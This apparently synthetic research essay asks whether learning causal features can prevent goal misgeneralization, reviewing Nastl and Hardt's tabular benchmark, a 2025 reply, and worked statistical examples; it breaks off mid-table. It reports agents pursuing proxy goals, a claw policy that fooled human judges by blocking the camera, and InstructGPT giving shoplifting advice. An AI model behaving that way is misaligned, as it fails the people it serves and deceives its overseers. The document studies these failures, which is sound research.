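# What the Evidence on Causal Predictors Implies for Preventing Goal Misgeneralization

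## Goal misgeneralization, causal features and the argument that links them

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

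One proposed remedy is to make systems learn which features of a task cause success and which merely accompany it. On this view, an agent that had learned that the coin was the source of its reward would have pursued the coin wherever it lay. But restricting models to causes has a weak record on ordinary prediction problems. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that models using only the causes of an outcome generalized no better than models using every available input. How much this weakens the case for the remedy depends on what the remedy claims.

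### Two failures that look similar

The coin game is a case of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and a reward function scores the results. Such an agent can also fail in a new situation by becoming incompetent, which is called capability misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both this failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Following the wrong partner led to a worse score than getting stuck, since an agent that does nothing usually scores around zero.

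Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a test. They compare the explanation that the system is an agent optimizing some reward function with the explanation that it is a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. The probability of a trajectory τ is p_agt(τ) under the first explanation, averaged over candidate reward functions, and p_dev(τ) under the second, averaged over candidate policies. A policy has undergone goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over its trajectories. The test classifies cases correctly in a small grid world, but the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation,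 meaning that a little extra tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. Their definition does not require the system to have any internal representation of a goal.

The two failures can need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one predicting the outcomes of its actions and the other predicting the reward for each outcome. Better outcome predictions make the agent less likely to blunder. But if its reward predictions are wrong, better outcome predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Anyone who proposes "learning the causes" as a remedy therefore has to specify which part should learn them.

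Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward, one that fails to match what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw but scored well by holding the claw between the ball and the camera, which made the human judges believe it had succeeded. Langosco and colleagues tell the two problems apart by whether the agent scores badly on the reward function that trained it, as the agent that ran past the coin did. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which in goal misgeneralization is correct but fits more than one goal.

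Outside toy environments, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in answer to a question about shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or the people rating its answers may have preferred harmful but helpful ones, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

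A misgeneralizing system follows a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended goal in training but can occur without it later. The proxy in the coin game was running to the right. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but not afterwards. They think almost any complex task will meet both conditions. Whether a system then learns the proxy or the goal depends largely on which is easier to learn, and the proxy often is.

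### Causes, correlates and domains

One small example illustrates most of the causal vocabulary. It appeared in a 2022 post about causal confusion and scaling on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on that post, quotes the example with its numbers. Someone wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny, and a model has to predict the ice cream purchases, which are its target. The sun is a causal feature, an input that influences the target. Because it also influences the shorts, it is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. A learner that treats the shorts as a cause of the ice cream purchases has mistaken a correlate for a cause, which is called causal confusion.

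An anticausal feature is an input that the target influences. An ice-cream wrapper in the person's pocket would be one. The usual medical example is a symptom, since the disease produces it. Anticausal features can be excellent predictors, often better than causes, but they may be less reliable in a new place. Even if influenza produces coughs at the same rate everywhere, how likely a patient with a cough is to have influenza depends on how common it is locally. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a training method that treats causal mechanisms as general and anticausal ones as specific to a setting.

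The literature uses "causal" inconsistently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes two ways of choosing predictors on causal grounds. One keeps only the causes of the outcome. The other can keep the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, leaves the remaining predictors with no information to add. This set can include consequences of the outcome, so a model built this way may rely on symptoms. Here, "causal feature" always means a feature that is a cause of the outcome.

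Causal knowledge matters most when someone acts. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation, in which P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after an outside intervention forces X to equal x. For example, handing out free shorts is an intervention that changes what people wear but leaves the weather, and therefore the ice cream, about the same. A causal model can be used to compute both probabilities, and a causal world model is a causal model of an agent's environment.

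Now let X stand for shorts, Y for ice cream and Z for sun. The post sets the chance of ice cream for a person in shorts at 90% when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. A model that cannot observe the sun has to work with the blend

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.90 · P(Z=1 | X=1) + 0.25 · P(Z=0 | X=1),

and the blend depends on the climate. Each place with its own climate is a domain, one setting from which data come. Any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets later is a distribution shift. If people in the new place merely wear shorts more often, the features have changed in frequency. If a person in shorts is now less likely to buy ice cream, that is a concept shift, a change between domains in how the target depends on the features.

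Suppose the sun shines on 80% of days in one town and 20% of days in another. In both towns, people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones, and the shorts have no effect on ice cream. We fit three predictors to data from the sunny town and then use them in the cloudy one.

| What the predictor observes | Estimate learned in the sunny town | True rate in the cloudy town | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
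| Shorts only | 86.2% with shorts, 57.5% without | 57.5% with shorts, 28.8% without | 28.7 points |
| Neither shorts nor sun | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
| Sun | 90% if sunny, 25% if cloudy | 90% if sunny, 25% if cloudy | none |

The predictor that uses sunshine transfers perfectly because the example satisfies the invariance assumption, which is that the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every domain. The assumption would fail if, for example, ice cream cost twice as much in the cloudy town and people there bought less of it even in sunshine.

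In the second row, nobody has recorded the weather, so a model restricted to causes has no inputs, and its estimates in the new town are further off than those of the model that used shorts. Shorts are a poor stand-in for the sun, but they carry some information about it. A non-causal feature can improve predictions in a new domain, even under concept shift, when some of the causes are missing from the data.

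The ranking changes when the models are used to choose actions. A shop owner in the sunny town who trusted the shorts predictor would expect a customer given free shorts every morning to buy ice cream on 86.2% of days. The customer would actually buy it on 77% of days, the same as without the gift. The model that ignores shorts gets this right, although it was the worst of the three at prediction in the new town. This is essentially the post's argument for causal models, which may predict less well and still be the better guide to what to do. A study that scores only predictions won't measure this advantage.

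### The remedy as an argument

In these terms, the argument that causal learning protects against goal misgeneralization has three premises. The numbered form is reconstructed from scattered remarks.

1. Training leaves a proxy and the intended goal tied together, so that a system can score well by following either.
2. A system that relies on what causes success will follow the intended goal when the two separate.
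3. Methods exist that make a system find those causes and rely on them.

If all three premises hold, training with such methods prevents goal misgeneralization. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. give good grounds for the first, at least in the environments they built. The second applies the feature claim, a broader claim that a system relying on the causes of the target generalizes better than one relying on all its correlates. The third is the method claim.

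Both claims have conditions that their short forms leave out. The feature claim depends on the invariance assumption and on the causes having been measured, and it predicts an advantage only where the correlates shift. The word "success" could also mean either the outcome the designers wanted or the reward the training program recorded. For the method claim, data alone may not be enough to determine the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt point out that a learner can know the joint distribution of a feature and a label perfectly and still be unable to tell, without further assumptions or data from interventions, whether the label causes the feature.

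The best-known family of methods for avoiding this problem uses data from several domains. Invariant prediction selects features, or learned representations, whose relation to the target is the same in every domain. Given records from both towns, labelled by town, it would discard shorts, because the ice-cream rate among people wearing them falls from 86.2% to 57.5%, and keep sun, because the rate on sunny days stays at 90%. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) minimizes average error over all the training data with no causal constraint, so it does not discard features on this basis. If the records included neither sun nor town labels, it would learn a blended rate for shorts that is wrong in both towns.

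### Who has proposed it

By 2019 the feature claim was common enough among researchers on causality that *Causal Regularization* (2019) described causal models as "more and more believed to be required" for generalization across domains. The paper recommends a stronger penalty on complex models but warns that this would not solve any of the hard problems of causal inference. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) applied the idea to systems that learn by copying an expert. These systems can mistake a correlate of the expert's actions for their cause, and the paper proposes learning the correct causal model to solve this. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls learning the causal structure of the environment a promising way to get policies that generalize to new environments, and presents invariant prediction as an alternative to working out an explicit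 causal graph.

All of this concerns generalization broadly. Direct proposals against goal misgeneralization are fewer and more tentative. In one sentence of their review of related work, Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments "might help" a model learn the true cause of its reward. They did not test this, but they did test more diverse training, which worked in the coin game. Their proposal also requires diverse environments, which is a serious condition because comparing domains can expose a proxy only if the proxy and the goal diverge in at least one of them.

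The 2022 post with the ice-cream example is more sceptical. It lists invariant prediction as one possible fix for causal confusion but raises three doubts: the method requires labels for which domain each piece of training data came from, which may be hard to get; it is unclear whether such methods work in practice; and even in principle they are probably not enough, because causal confusion is the harder problem.

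Other writers on goal misgeneralization propose remedies that do not involve causal learning. Shah and colleagues discuss several techniques, including more diverse training data, systems that consider several candidate goals and defer to humans when these conflict, a better understanding of why training favours some solutions over others, and tools for inspecting a model's internal computation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes to identify situations in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour and to train on them. This approach assumes that such situations are accessible before deployment and that the reward in them reliably favours the true goal, but it needs no causal model. Causal learning therefore has some support in the literature as a remedy, mostly from work on neighbouring problems. Nobody has made a case for using it against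 goal misgeneralization that is as detailed as the work on causal learning in prediction.

### Three conclusions from a weak record

Nastl and Hardt tested predictors on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, predictors that used all available features were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the training domain and in new domains. The shift gap (accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain) was also no better for the causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt conclude that someone who wants to generalize to new domains might as well train the best possible model on all available features.

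That advice is for people who predict outcomes from tabular data. A sceptic might extend it to goal misgeneralization by assuming that predicting a recorded outcome is enough like learning what to pursue. A reader who grants this for the sake of argument could draw any of three conclusions, each needing different evidence.

The bluntest reading is that the feature claim is false and relying on causes does not help. To establish this, a study would need inputs that are causes of the target, with no important causes missing, a target that depends on them in the same way in both domains, and a shift large enough to disturb the correlates. If the all-features predictor still did as well as the causal one or better, that would be strong evidence against the feature claim. Without those conditions the result is harder to interpret, as the table of ice-cream predictors shows. *A Shift in Perspective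 on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, makes this objection. It reports that several of the supposedly causal features underwent concept shift while some non-causal features stayed stable, and it concludes that the assumptions behind causal generalization did not hold in that data. This defends the feature claim, but if causes measured in the real world often violate the invariance assumption, the claim could be true in theory and still be of little use to anyone training a system.

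A defender of the remedy might give up the method claim and keep the feature claim, arguing that causes would help if training could find them. Evidence for this would be that, in the same environment, a system given the true causes by the experimenter holds up under a shift, while a system that has to find them with an existing method does not. Nastl and Hardt also report that causal learning methods designed for new domains did no better than standard predictors trained on the hand-picked causal features, and that algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or chose variables that did no better than the hand-picked ones. On their own, these results cannot show that the method claim is the one that fails. The hand-picked features had already done worse than the full set, so a method that recovered them perfectly would have done worse too. Testing the method claim requires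 an environment where knowing the causes helps.

The worry may also be overstated because ordinary training may generalize well enough. The correlates that systems rely on could be mostly stable, or large models could infer hidden causes without explicit instruction. The comment on the 2022 post supports the second possibility, suggesting that a deep network that observes shorts, sunscreen and ice cream together might infer something that plays the role of the sun. A reply on the same page, defending the post, argues that a model trained on fixed data can form such a hypothesis but cannot confirm it without domain labels or interventions.

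Small losses of accuracy between states or hospitals would only weakly support this third conclusion, because the shift may not have separated any proxy from its goal. Better evidence would come from separating the two on purpose in many different tasks and counting how often systems with ordinary training still follow the goal. Ordinary training failed one such test, the coin game, but a handful of failures can't establish a rate. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were built to produce goal misgeneralization and so provide little information about how likely it is in practice. They suggest estimating what fraction of the features that never varied in training cause the failure when varied at test time. If that fraction were low across realistic tasks, and the systems remained competent, there would be less reason to worry, whether or not causal methods work.

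## What the tests on tabular data measured and found

### Tasks and domains

Nastl and Hardt assembled 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a working adult earns at least $56,000 a year or whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Fourteen come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that divides tabular datasets into domains so that researchers can study distribution shift. The other two use American surveys of medical spending and household income. In each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on one part of the population and tested them on another. These are ten of the tasks:

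| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | US region (test: New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | US region (test: the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | Education (test: no high-school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Public health coverage | Disability status | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass index (test: overweight or obese) | 18 | 14 | 5 |
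| Hospital mortality | Insurance type (test: Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Sepsis | Length of stay in intensive care | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| College completion | Type of institution | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| ASSISTments (correct answers in an online learning tool) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Populations split by region are alike in most respects, whereas those split by disability or body weight differ in something that bears directly on the target.

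### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt labeled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal set contains all of these features, along with features that affect the target but may also respond to it and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. The rule for anticausal features is the same with the direction reversed. Nastl and Hardt based the labels on published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner.

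The diabetes task, for example, has 25 features from an American health survey. Nastl and Hardt labelled four of them causal: education, sex, marital status (stress in a marriage appears to raise the risk) and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They labelled thirteen more, including body-mass index, diet, exercise, drinking and income, only arguably causal, because diabetes can also affect them. People with a diagnosis have reason to eat better and exercise, insulin treatment can add weight, and the illness can limit what someone earns. Six features are anticausal, among them high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. Health insurance is also anticausal, because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get covered. The other two features, state and survey year, belong to none of these groups.

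The causal predictor of diabetes therefore doesn't use body weight. Age and family history, both well-known risk factors, are not among the 25 features, so even the arguably causal set lacks important causes. Similarly, the causal features for the income task are age, sex, race and place of birth, while education, occupation and hours worked are only arguably causal. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes, so they introduced the arguably causal set, which is the fairer test of the feature claim.

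### Training and choosing the models

Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model on each task and feature set, from tree ensembles and neural networks to methods designed for new domains. Eight of the 16 tasks had too few training domains for those methods, so they used only 12 kinds there. They ran 50 trials of each kind with different settings and kept the model with the best accuracy on validation data from the training domain. With three feature sets per task, this made 42,000 models. Robustness checks and other supplementary experiments added about 468,000 more.

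Selecting models by validation accuracy in the training domain matches the situation of someone who must deploy a model without labelled data from the new domain. It also favours models that rely on any correlates that predict well in training. If those correlates had stopped predicting well in the new domains, the all-features predictors selected this way should have performed badly there.

### Accuracy and the shift gap

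In all 16 tasks, predictors using all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain, up to error bars. Predictors using the arguably causal features also beat those using the causal features in all 16 tasks, again up to error bars. The size of the advantage varies a lot. In the diabetes task, accuracies from a constant guess to the best model span little more than one percentage point, so the features hardly affect accuracy. In the income task, accuracy in New England ranges from about 60% to about 80%.

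In 7 of 16 tasks, models with only causal features essentially predicted the majority label for everyone, so they had learned almost nothing whose transfer could be tested. These tasks show that a handful of mostly demographic features can predict poorly, not that causal relations are unstable.

The shift gap is usually negative, since accuracy tends to fall in a new domain. The all-features predictors lost significantly less accuracy than the causal ones in 7 of 16 tasks. The causal predictors did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, and only by predicting the majority label. If 90% of patients survived in both domains, always guessing "survives" would be 90% accurate in both, so the shift gap would be zero even though the predictor identified none of the deaths. The gap is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

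The comparison between all features and the arguably causal ones is more informative, because their shift gaps were indistinguishable in 15 of 16 tasks. Adding features that are not even arguably causal improved accuracy or left it about the same, and did not measurably reduce stability. In some tasks this is close to inevitable because the two sets are nearly the same (for sepsis, they share 39 of 40 features). The result means more for college completion, where 84 of the 118 features fall outside the arguably causal set, and for voting, where 18 of 54 do.

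### What the other features contributed

Five tasks had anticausal features. Predictors using only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training domain in all five tasks, and did extremely badly in the new domain in two. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. Nastl and Hardt call this "astounding". It is less surprising given that a feature can be useless alone but informative in combination with others, though they don't establish that this is the reason.

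Nastl and Hardt also removed the anticausal and other non-causal features one at a time to see which ones mattered. For income, accuracy in the new domain dropped significantly without marital status or without insurance through an employer. For sepsis, it dropped without the hospital's identity. They suggest that marital status and insurance reflect a person's social and economic position, and that hospitals serve populations with different risks. If so, these features are proxies for causes that are poorly recorded or missing from the data, as shorts were when nobody had recorded the weather.

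Eight tasks had enough training domains for causal training methods such as invariant risk minimization, and in 8 of 8 these methods failed to beat other models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes rarely named any:

- Invariant causal prediction, which compares domains, returned causes in 1 of 6 tasks.
- The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, returned some in 4 of 14.
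- FCI, a version of PC that allows for unrecorded variables, did so in 1 of 14.

For diabetes, both PC and FCI named high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt had labelled it a consequence.

### Robustness checks and one exception

Since some of the causal labels are probably wrong, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after dropping each causal feature in turn, and again after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Almost nothing beat the full set. These checks protect well against one mistaken label. They do less to rule out that some small set of features is stable, since the income task alone has about 8 million subsets. They also can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded.

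The exception was ASSISTments, in which models predict whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. Dropping the feature that records which skill a problem tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new schools. Every random subset of features that outperformed the full set lacked this one. The exception doesn't support the feature claim, because the only feature whose removal helped is almost certainly a cause of whether the student succeeds. Nastl and Hardt regard it as one of the better examples of a causal feature in their study. They observe that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools but don't explain the effect. Perhaps some schools teach rounding better than others, or perhaps the models had seen too few examples of the skills that the new schools practise.

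### How Nastl and Hardt interpret the results

In theory, there is a limit on how badly a causal predictor can do in the worst case, provided that the invariance assumption holds and the data include all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to have refuted this. They conclude that tabular data like theirs are unlikely to meet the assumptions, and that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to produce real datasets where the techniques succeed. They add that this would not surprise social scientists, because effects often vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California.

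They do point to cases where causal modelling might help. In one, researchers in the 1990s built a model to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In the data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment protected them. A model that learned to associate asthma with low risk would be accurate under that policy, but it would dangerously underestimate the risk to asthmatics if doctors sent them home because of its predictions. This is closer to the problem in goal misgeneralization than a move from one region to another, because the correlation fails when doctors act on it.

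### When one predictor is best everywhere

Nastl and Hardt also offer the beginning of a theoretical explanation. They argue that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in every other. Standard models often come close to this Bayes optimal classifier on tabular data, which is part of Nastl and Hardt's case for using every available feature.

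Their remark leaves open what the weights may depend on, and its truth turns on this. Let P(x, y) be the probability of features x together with label y in one domain, and let Q(x, y) = w(x, y) · P(x, y) be the same probability in another domain, with every weight w positive. Then

Q(y | x) = w(x, y) · P(y | x) / Σ_y′ w(x, y′) · P(y′ | x).

If the weights depend only on x, they cancel. Q(y | x) then equals P(y | x), and the best guess for each x is the same in both domains. If the weights also depend on y, the more common label for a given x can change, and the best classifier changes with it. (The exception is a target that the features determine completely, because positive weights cannot make an impossible label possible.)

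The two towns in the ice-cream example are a counterexample to the unrestricted version. For a model whose only input is whether a person wears shorts, each town is a positive reweighting of the other, since every combination of clothing and purchase occurs in both. Among people without shorts, 57.5% buy ice cream in the sunny town and 28.8% in the cloudy one, so the best guess switches from "buys" to "doesn't buy". Going from the sunny town to the cloudy one, the weight for people without shorts depends on the label, at about 1.07 for buyers and 3.56 for non-buyers.

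With sunshine added to the records, the weights depend only on sunshine, and the best guesses are the same in both towns. Leaving out a column can therefore create a concept shift that the fuller data did not have. This is a reason to expect predictors that use all the features to do well, but only if those features capture nearly everything relevant that differs between the domains, a condition the reweighting argument depends on but cannot establish.

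### The 2025 reply

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, by Damian Machlanski and colleagues, examined the three tasks with the largest accuracy gaps between causal and all-features predictors: income, public health coverage and voting. Nastl and Hardt had plotted concept shift for each feature in an appendix, and Machlanski and colleagues coloured the features in those plots by their causal labels. Many of the largest shifts belonged to features labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the public coverage task. Many of the non-causal features had little or no concept shift. Only the all-features predictors could use these stable features, which would explain the accuracy gaps.

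Machlanski and colleagues give two possible reasons for the shifts, wrong labels and unmeasured confounders. Better causal knowledge would correct wrong labels, but relabelling the recorded features would not supply a missing cause. The class-size example suggests a third possibility, that the labels are right but the causes have different effects in different places. Race affects income partly through discrimination, which may not be equally strong in New England and elsewhere.

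Some of the shift may also come from how the tasks define their domains. The public coverage task divides people by whether they have a disability, and its features include difficulties with vision and cognition, which are themselves disabilities. These features can hardly vary among people without a disability, so a model trained on that group cannot learn their effect.

Concept shift in one feature is also different from a failure of the invariance assumption, which concerns the target given all its direct causes together. The relation between the target and a single cause can change because the mix of other causes has changed, even if the underlying mechanism is the same everywhere. The plots are therefore good evidence that a model with only some of the causes could not rely on those causes, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ.

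To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of features they call non-causal, and s controls the concept shift. In training, s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the all-features predictor did better, and when s became −1, the causal predictor did. If x and r are independent with mean zero, the squared error beyond the noise is (1 − s)² · Var(b·r) for the all-features predictor and s² · Var(b·r) for the causal one, so the causal predictor wins only once s falls below 1/2.

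Although r is called non-causal, the equation computes y from r in the same way as from x. The simulation shows that it helps to drop features whose relation to the target reverses. The real data cast doubt on whether those features are the non-causal ones.

The reply defends the feature claim only where the claim's conditions hold, which gives up most of its practical value on data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues write that one can rarely claim to have included all the causes of a target. Nastl and Hardt had published research and expert advice to draw on, and if their selections still failed the conditions, other people's selections will often fail them too.

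The reply criticizes the original study for not checking that features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check needs labelled data from several domains, and including the test domain would use information that nobody has before deployment. The check would also select stable features whether or not they are causes. The reply's diagnosis covers only 3 of the 16 tasks, the ones where causal predictors had done worst.

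### Causes as a hint

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results from a looser use of causal information. CAFE is a program that constructs new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns. It first estimates a causal graph from the data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and the rest. It then searches for useful combinations, favouring the causes, but it may use any feature. The paper therefore doesn't test whether a model should be restricted to causes.

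Malarkkan and colleagues tested it on Folktables, the collection of American census data that is also the source of Nastl and Hardt's income task. They compared it with the raw features and with GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The percentage is the share of the original score that remained after the shift.

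| Shift | Raw features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 → 0.688 (85%) | 0.812 → 0.633 (78%) | 0.799 → 0.737 (92%) |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 → 0.666 (82%) | 0.750 → 0.392 (52%) | 0.804 → 0.765 (95%) |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 → 0.597 (87%) | 0.757 → 0.371 (49%) | 0.789 → 0.721 (91%) |

The share of its score that a model retains can mislead in the same way as the shift gap. A model that fell from 0.60 to 0.57 would retain 95% of its score but still do worse in the new domain than the raw features did in every row. In these tests, though, CAFE also had higher absolute scores after the shift, beating the raw features by 5 to 12 points.

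It is less clear how much of this is due to causal information. Unlike the raw-feature baseline, CAFE uses constructed features, and its search differs from GRFG's in more than the causal grouping. Malarkkan and colleagues did run the right kind of control, replacing the causal groups with random groups of the same size. Causal grouping gained 5–12% over random grouping, compared with 2–6% for grouping by correlation. But they report these gains in aggregate over a selection of datasets, not for the three census shifts, and their census scores have no error bars. The census scores also can't be compared with Nastl and Hardt's, which measure accuracy on different splits.

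Malarkkan and colleagues also ran tests that deliberately broke the assumptions. On a dataset with a known causal structure, CAFE's lead over GRFG was 4.3% when they removed one true cause and 1.2% when they removed three. When they altered the strength of the relation between the target and its causes, CAFE kept its lead under small and moderate changes (magnitudes of 0.1 and 0.3) but lost it at 0.5.

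## How large a shift must be before causal predictors win

Nobody chose the regions, schools and patient groups in the tabular studies to make the correlates fail. The mathematical case for causal predictors concerns the worst possible domain, which is a much harsher test. Whether the tabular results are surprising depends on how far real domains are from that worst case.

### The worst-case guarantee

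*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves a general version of the guarantee. Take a set S of features such that the target Y, given those features, has the same distribution in every domain. If the invariance assumption holds and the data include all the direct causes of Y, the direct causes form such a set. The predictor built on them is f_S(x) = E[Y | X_S = x_S], the average of Y among cases with those values, and it satisfies

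f_S ∈ argmin_f sup_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

No continuous function of the features has a smaller maximum squared error over 𝒫 than f_S. 𝒫 contains every distribution that preserves the relation between Y and the features in S and meets a technical condition on densities. Everything else may change, including how common the causes are and how the other features relate to Y.

Each domain in 𝒫 has a twin, also in 𝒫, in which the causes and the target behave as before but every other feature is random noise. No predictor can beat f_S in the twin, because only the causes carry information about Y there. f_S makes the same error in both domains, since it ignores the features that changed. So every other predictor's worst-case error over 𝒫 is at least as large as that of f_S.

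The argument depends entirely on the twin domains, where the correlates turn into noise. If someone doesn't expect that to happen, the argument gives them no reason to drop the correlates. An all-features predictor could be more accurate in every domain that anyone ever encounters and still have the larger maximum error, because the maximum also covers the twin domains.

The guarantee also does not extend to everything that is stable in some sense. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) constructs a case with a target and two of its consequences, where one consequence also depends on the other. Only one of the two mechanisms changes, yet a predictor that uses the unchanging one can have a larger squared error than a constant guess.

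### A worked example

Let X be exposure to a pollutant, Y the resulting lung damage, and R a score for coughing, which the damage causes:

Y = X + e,  R = sY + n.

X, e and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number s is how strongly damage shows up as coughing, and in training it equals 1. In a new hospital where patients take cough medicine, s might be lower. If the sickest patients take the most medicine, s could even be negative.

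The causal predictor is X, and its squared error is the variance of e, which is 1 in every domain. The all-features predictor exploits the fact that in training R − X = e + n. Half of that difference is the best estimate of e, so the predictor is X + 0.5(R − X), or 0.5X + 0.5R. Its error in a domain with strength s is

0.25(1 − s)² + (1 − 0.5s)² + 0.25 = 0.5s² − 1.5s + 1.5.

Setting this equal to 1 gives s = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The coughing score has to lose more than 60% of its response to the damage before the causal predictor has the lower error. The two errors are equal again at about s = 2.62, where coughing has become so sensitive to the damage that the all-features predictor responds too strongly. Some shifts reduce the all-features error below its training level, such as s = 1.5, where it is 0.375.

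Without n, R = sY. In training, R equals Y, so the all-features predictor uses R alone. Its error is 2(1 − s)², which exceeds 1 when s falls below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

| s | Causal predictor | All features, noise in R | All features, no noise in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 |

A less noisy correlate withstands a slightly larger shift but then fails much worse. This failure can't be predicted from training accuracy, since the predictor with zero training error is the one whose error reaches 8.

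The crossing also depends on how much the causes explain. Put n back and let e have variance v, so that X accounts for a share 1/(1 + v) of the variation in Y. The crossing is then the smaller root of

s² − 2·((2 + v)/(1 + v))·s + 2/(1 + v) = 0.

If X explains 80% of the variation, the causal predictor wins once s falls below about 0.52. If it explains 10%, s has to fall below about 0.10. This matters for the tabular results, where models with only the causal features often did no better than guessing the majority label. Those were classification tasks, so these thresholds don't apply directly, but it should still be true that when the recorded causes explain little, a correlate must lose nearly all its predictive value before dropping it improves predictions.

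### Insurance against shifts of limited size

If s is known never to fall below 0.2, the causal predictor is no longer the best choice even for the worst case. The predictor 0.9X + 0.1R has an error of 0.82 in training and 0.98 at s = 0.2, and its error stays below 1 in between. A little weight on R helps as long as R keeps some positive relation to Y. If the correlation can vanish (s = 0), no predictor has a smaller maximum error than X, even if the correlation never reverses.

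*Anchor regression* (2018) turns this kind of compromise into a method. An anchor is a variable from outside the system that marks differences in the data, such as the hospital a record came from. With hospitals as anchors, and all variables centred, the method picks the linear predictor that minimizes

(error around each hospital's average) + γ · (error in the hospital averages).

At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares. According to *Rejoinder* (Bühlmann, 2020), it adjusts for the hospital at γ = 0, and as γ goes to infinity it becomes two-stage least squares, a standard technique for estimating causal effects.

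A variant of the coughing example shows the whole range. Here s is still 1, but hospitals score coughs differently, so R = Y + n + δ, with δ = 1 in one training hospital and δ = −1 in the other. For a predictor with weight w on R and 1 − w on X, the objective is (1 − w)² + w² + γw², which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γ).

| γ | Weight on R | Error at δ = ±1 | Error at δ = ±2 | Error at δ = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
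| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
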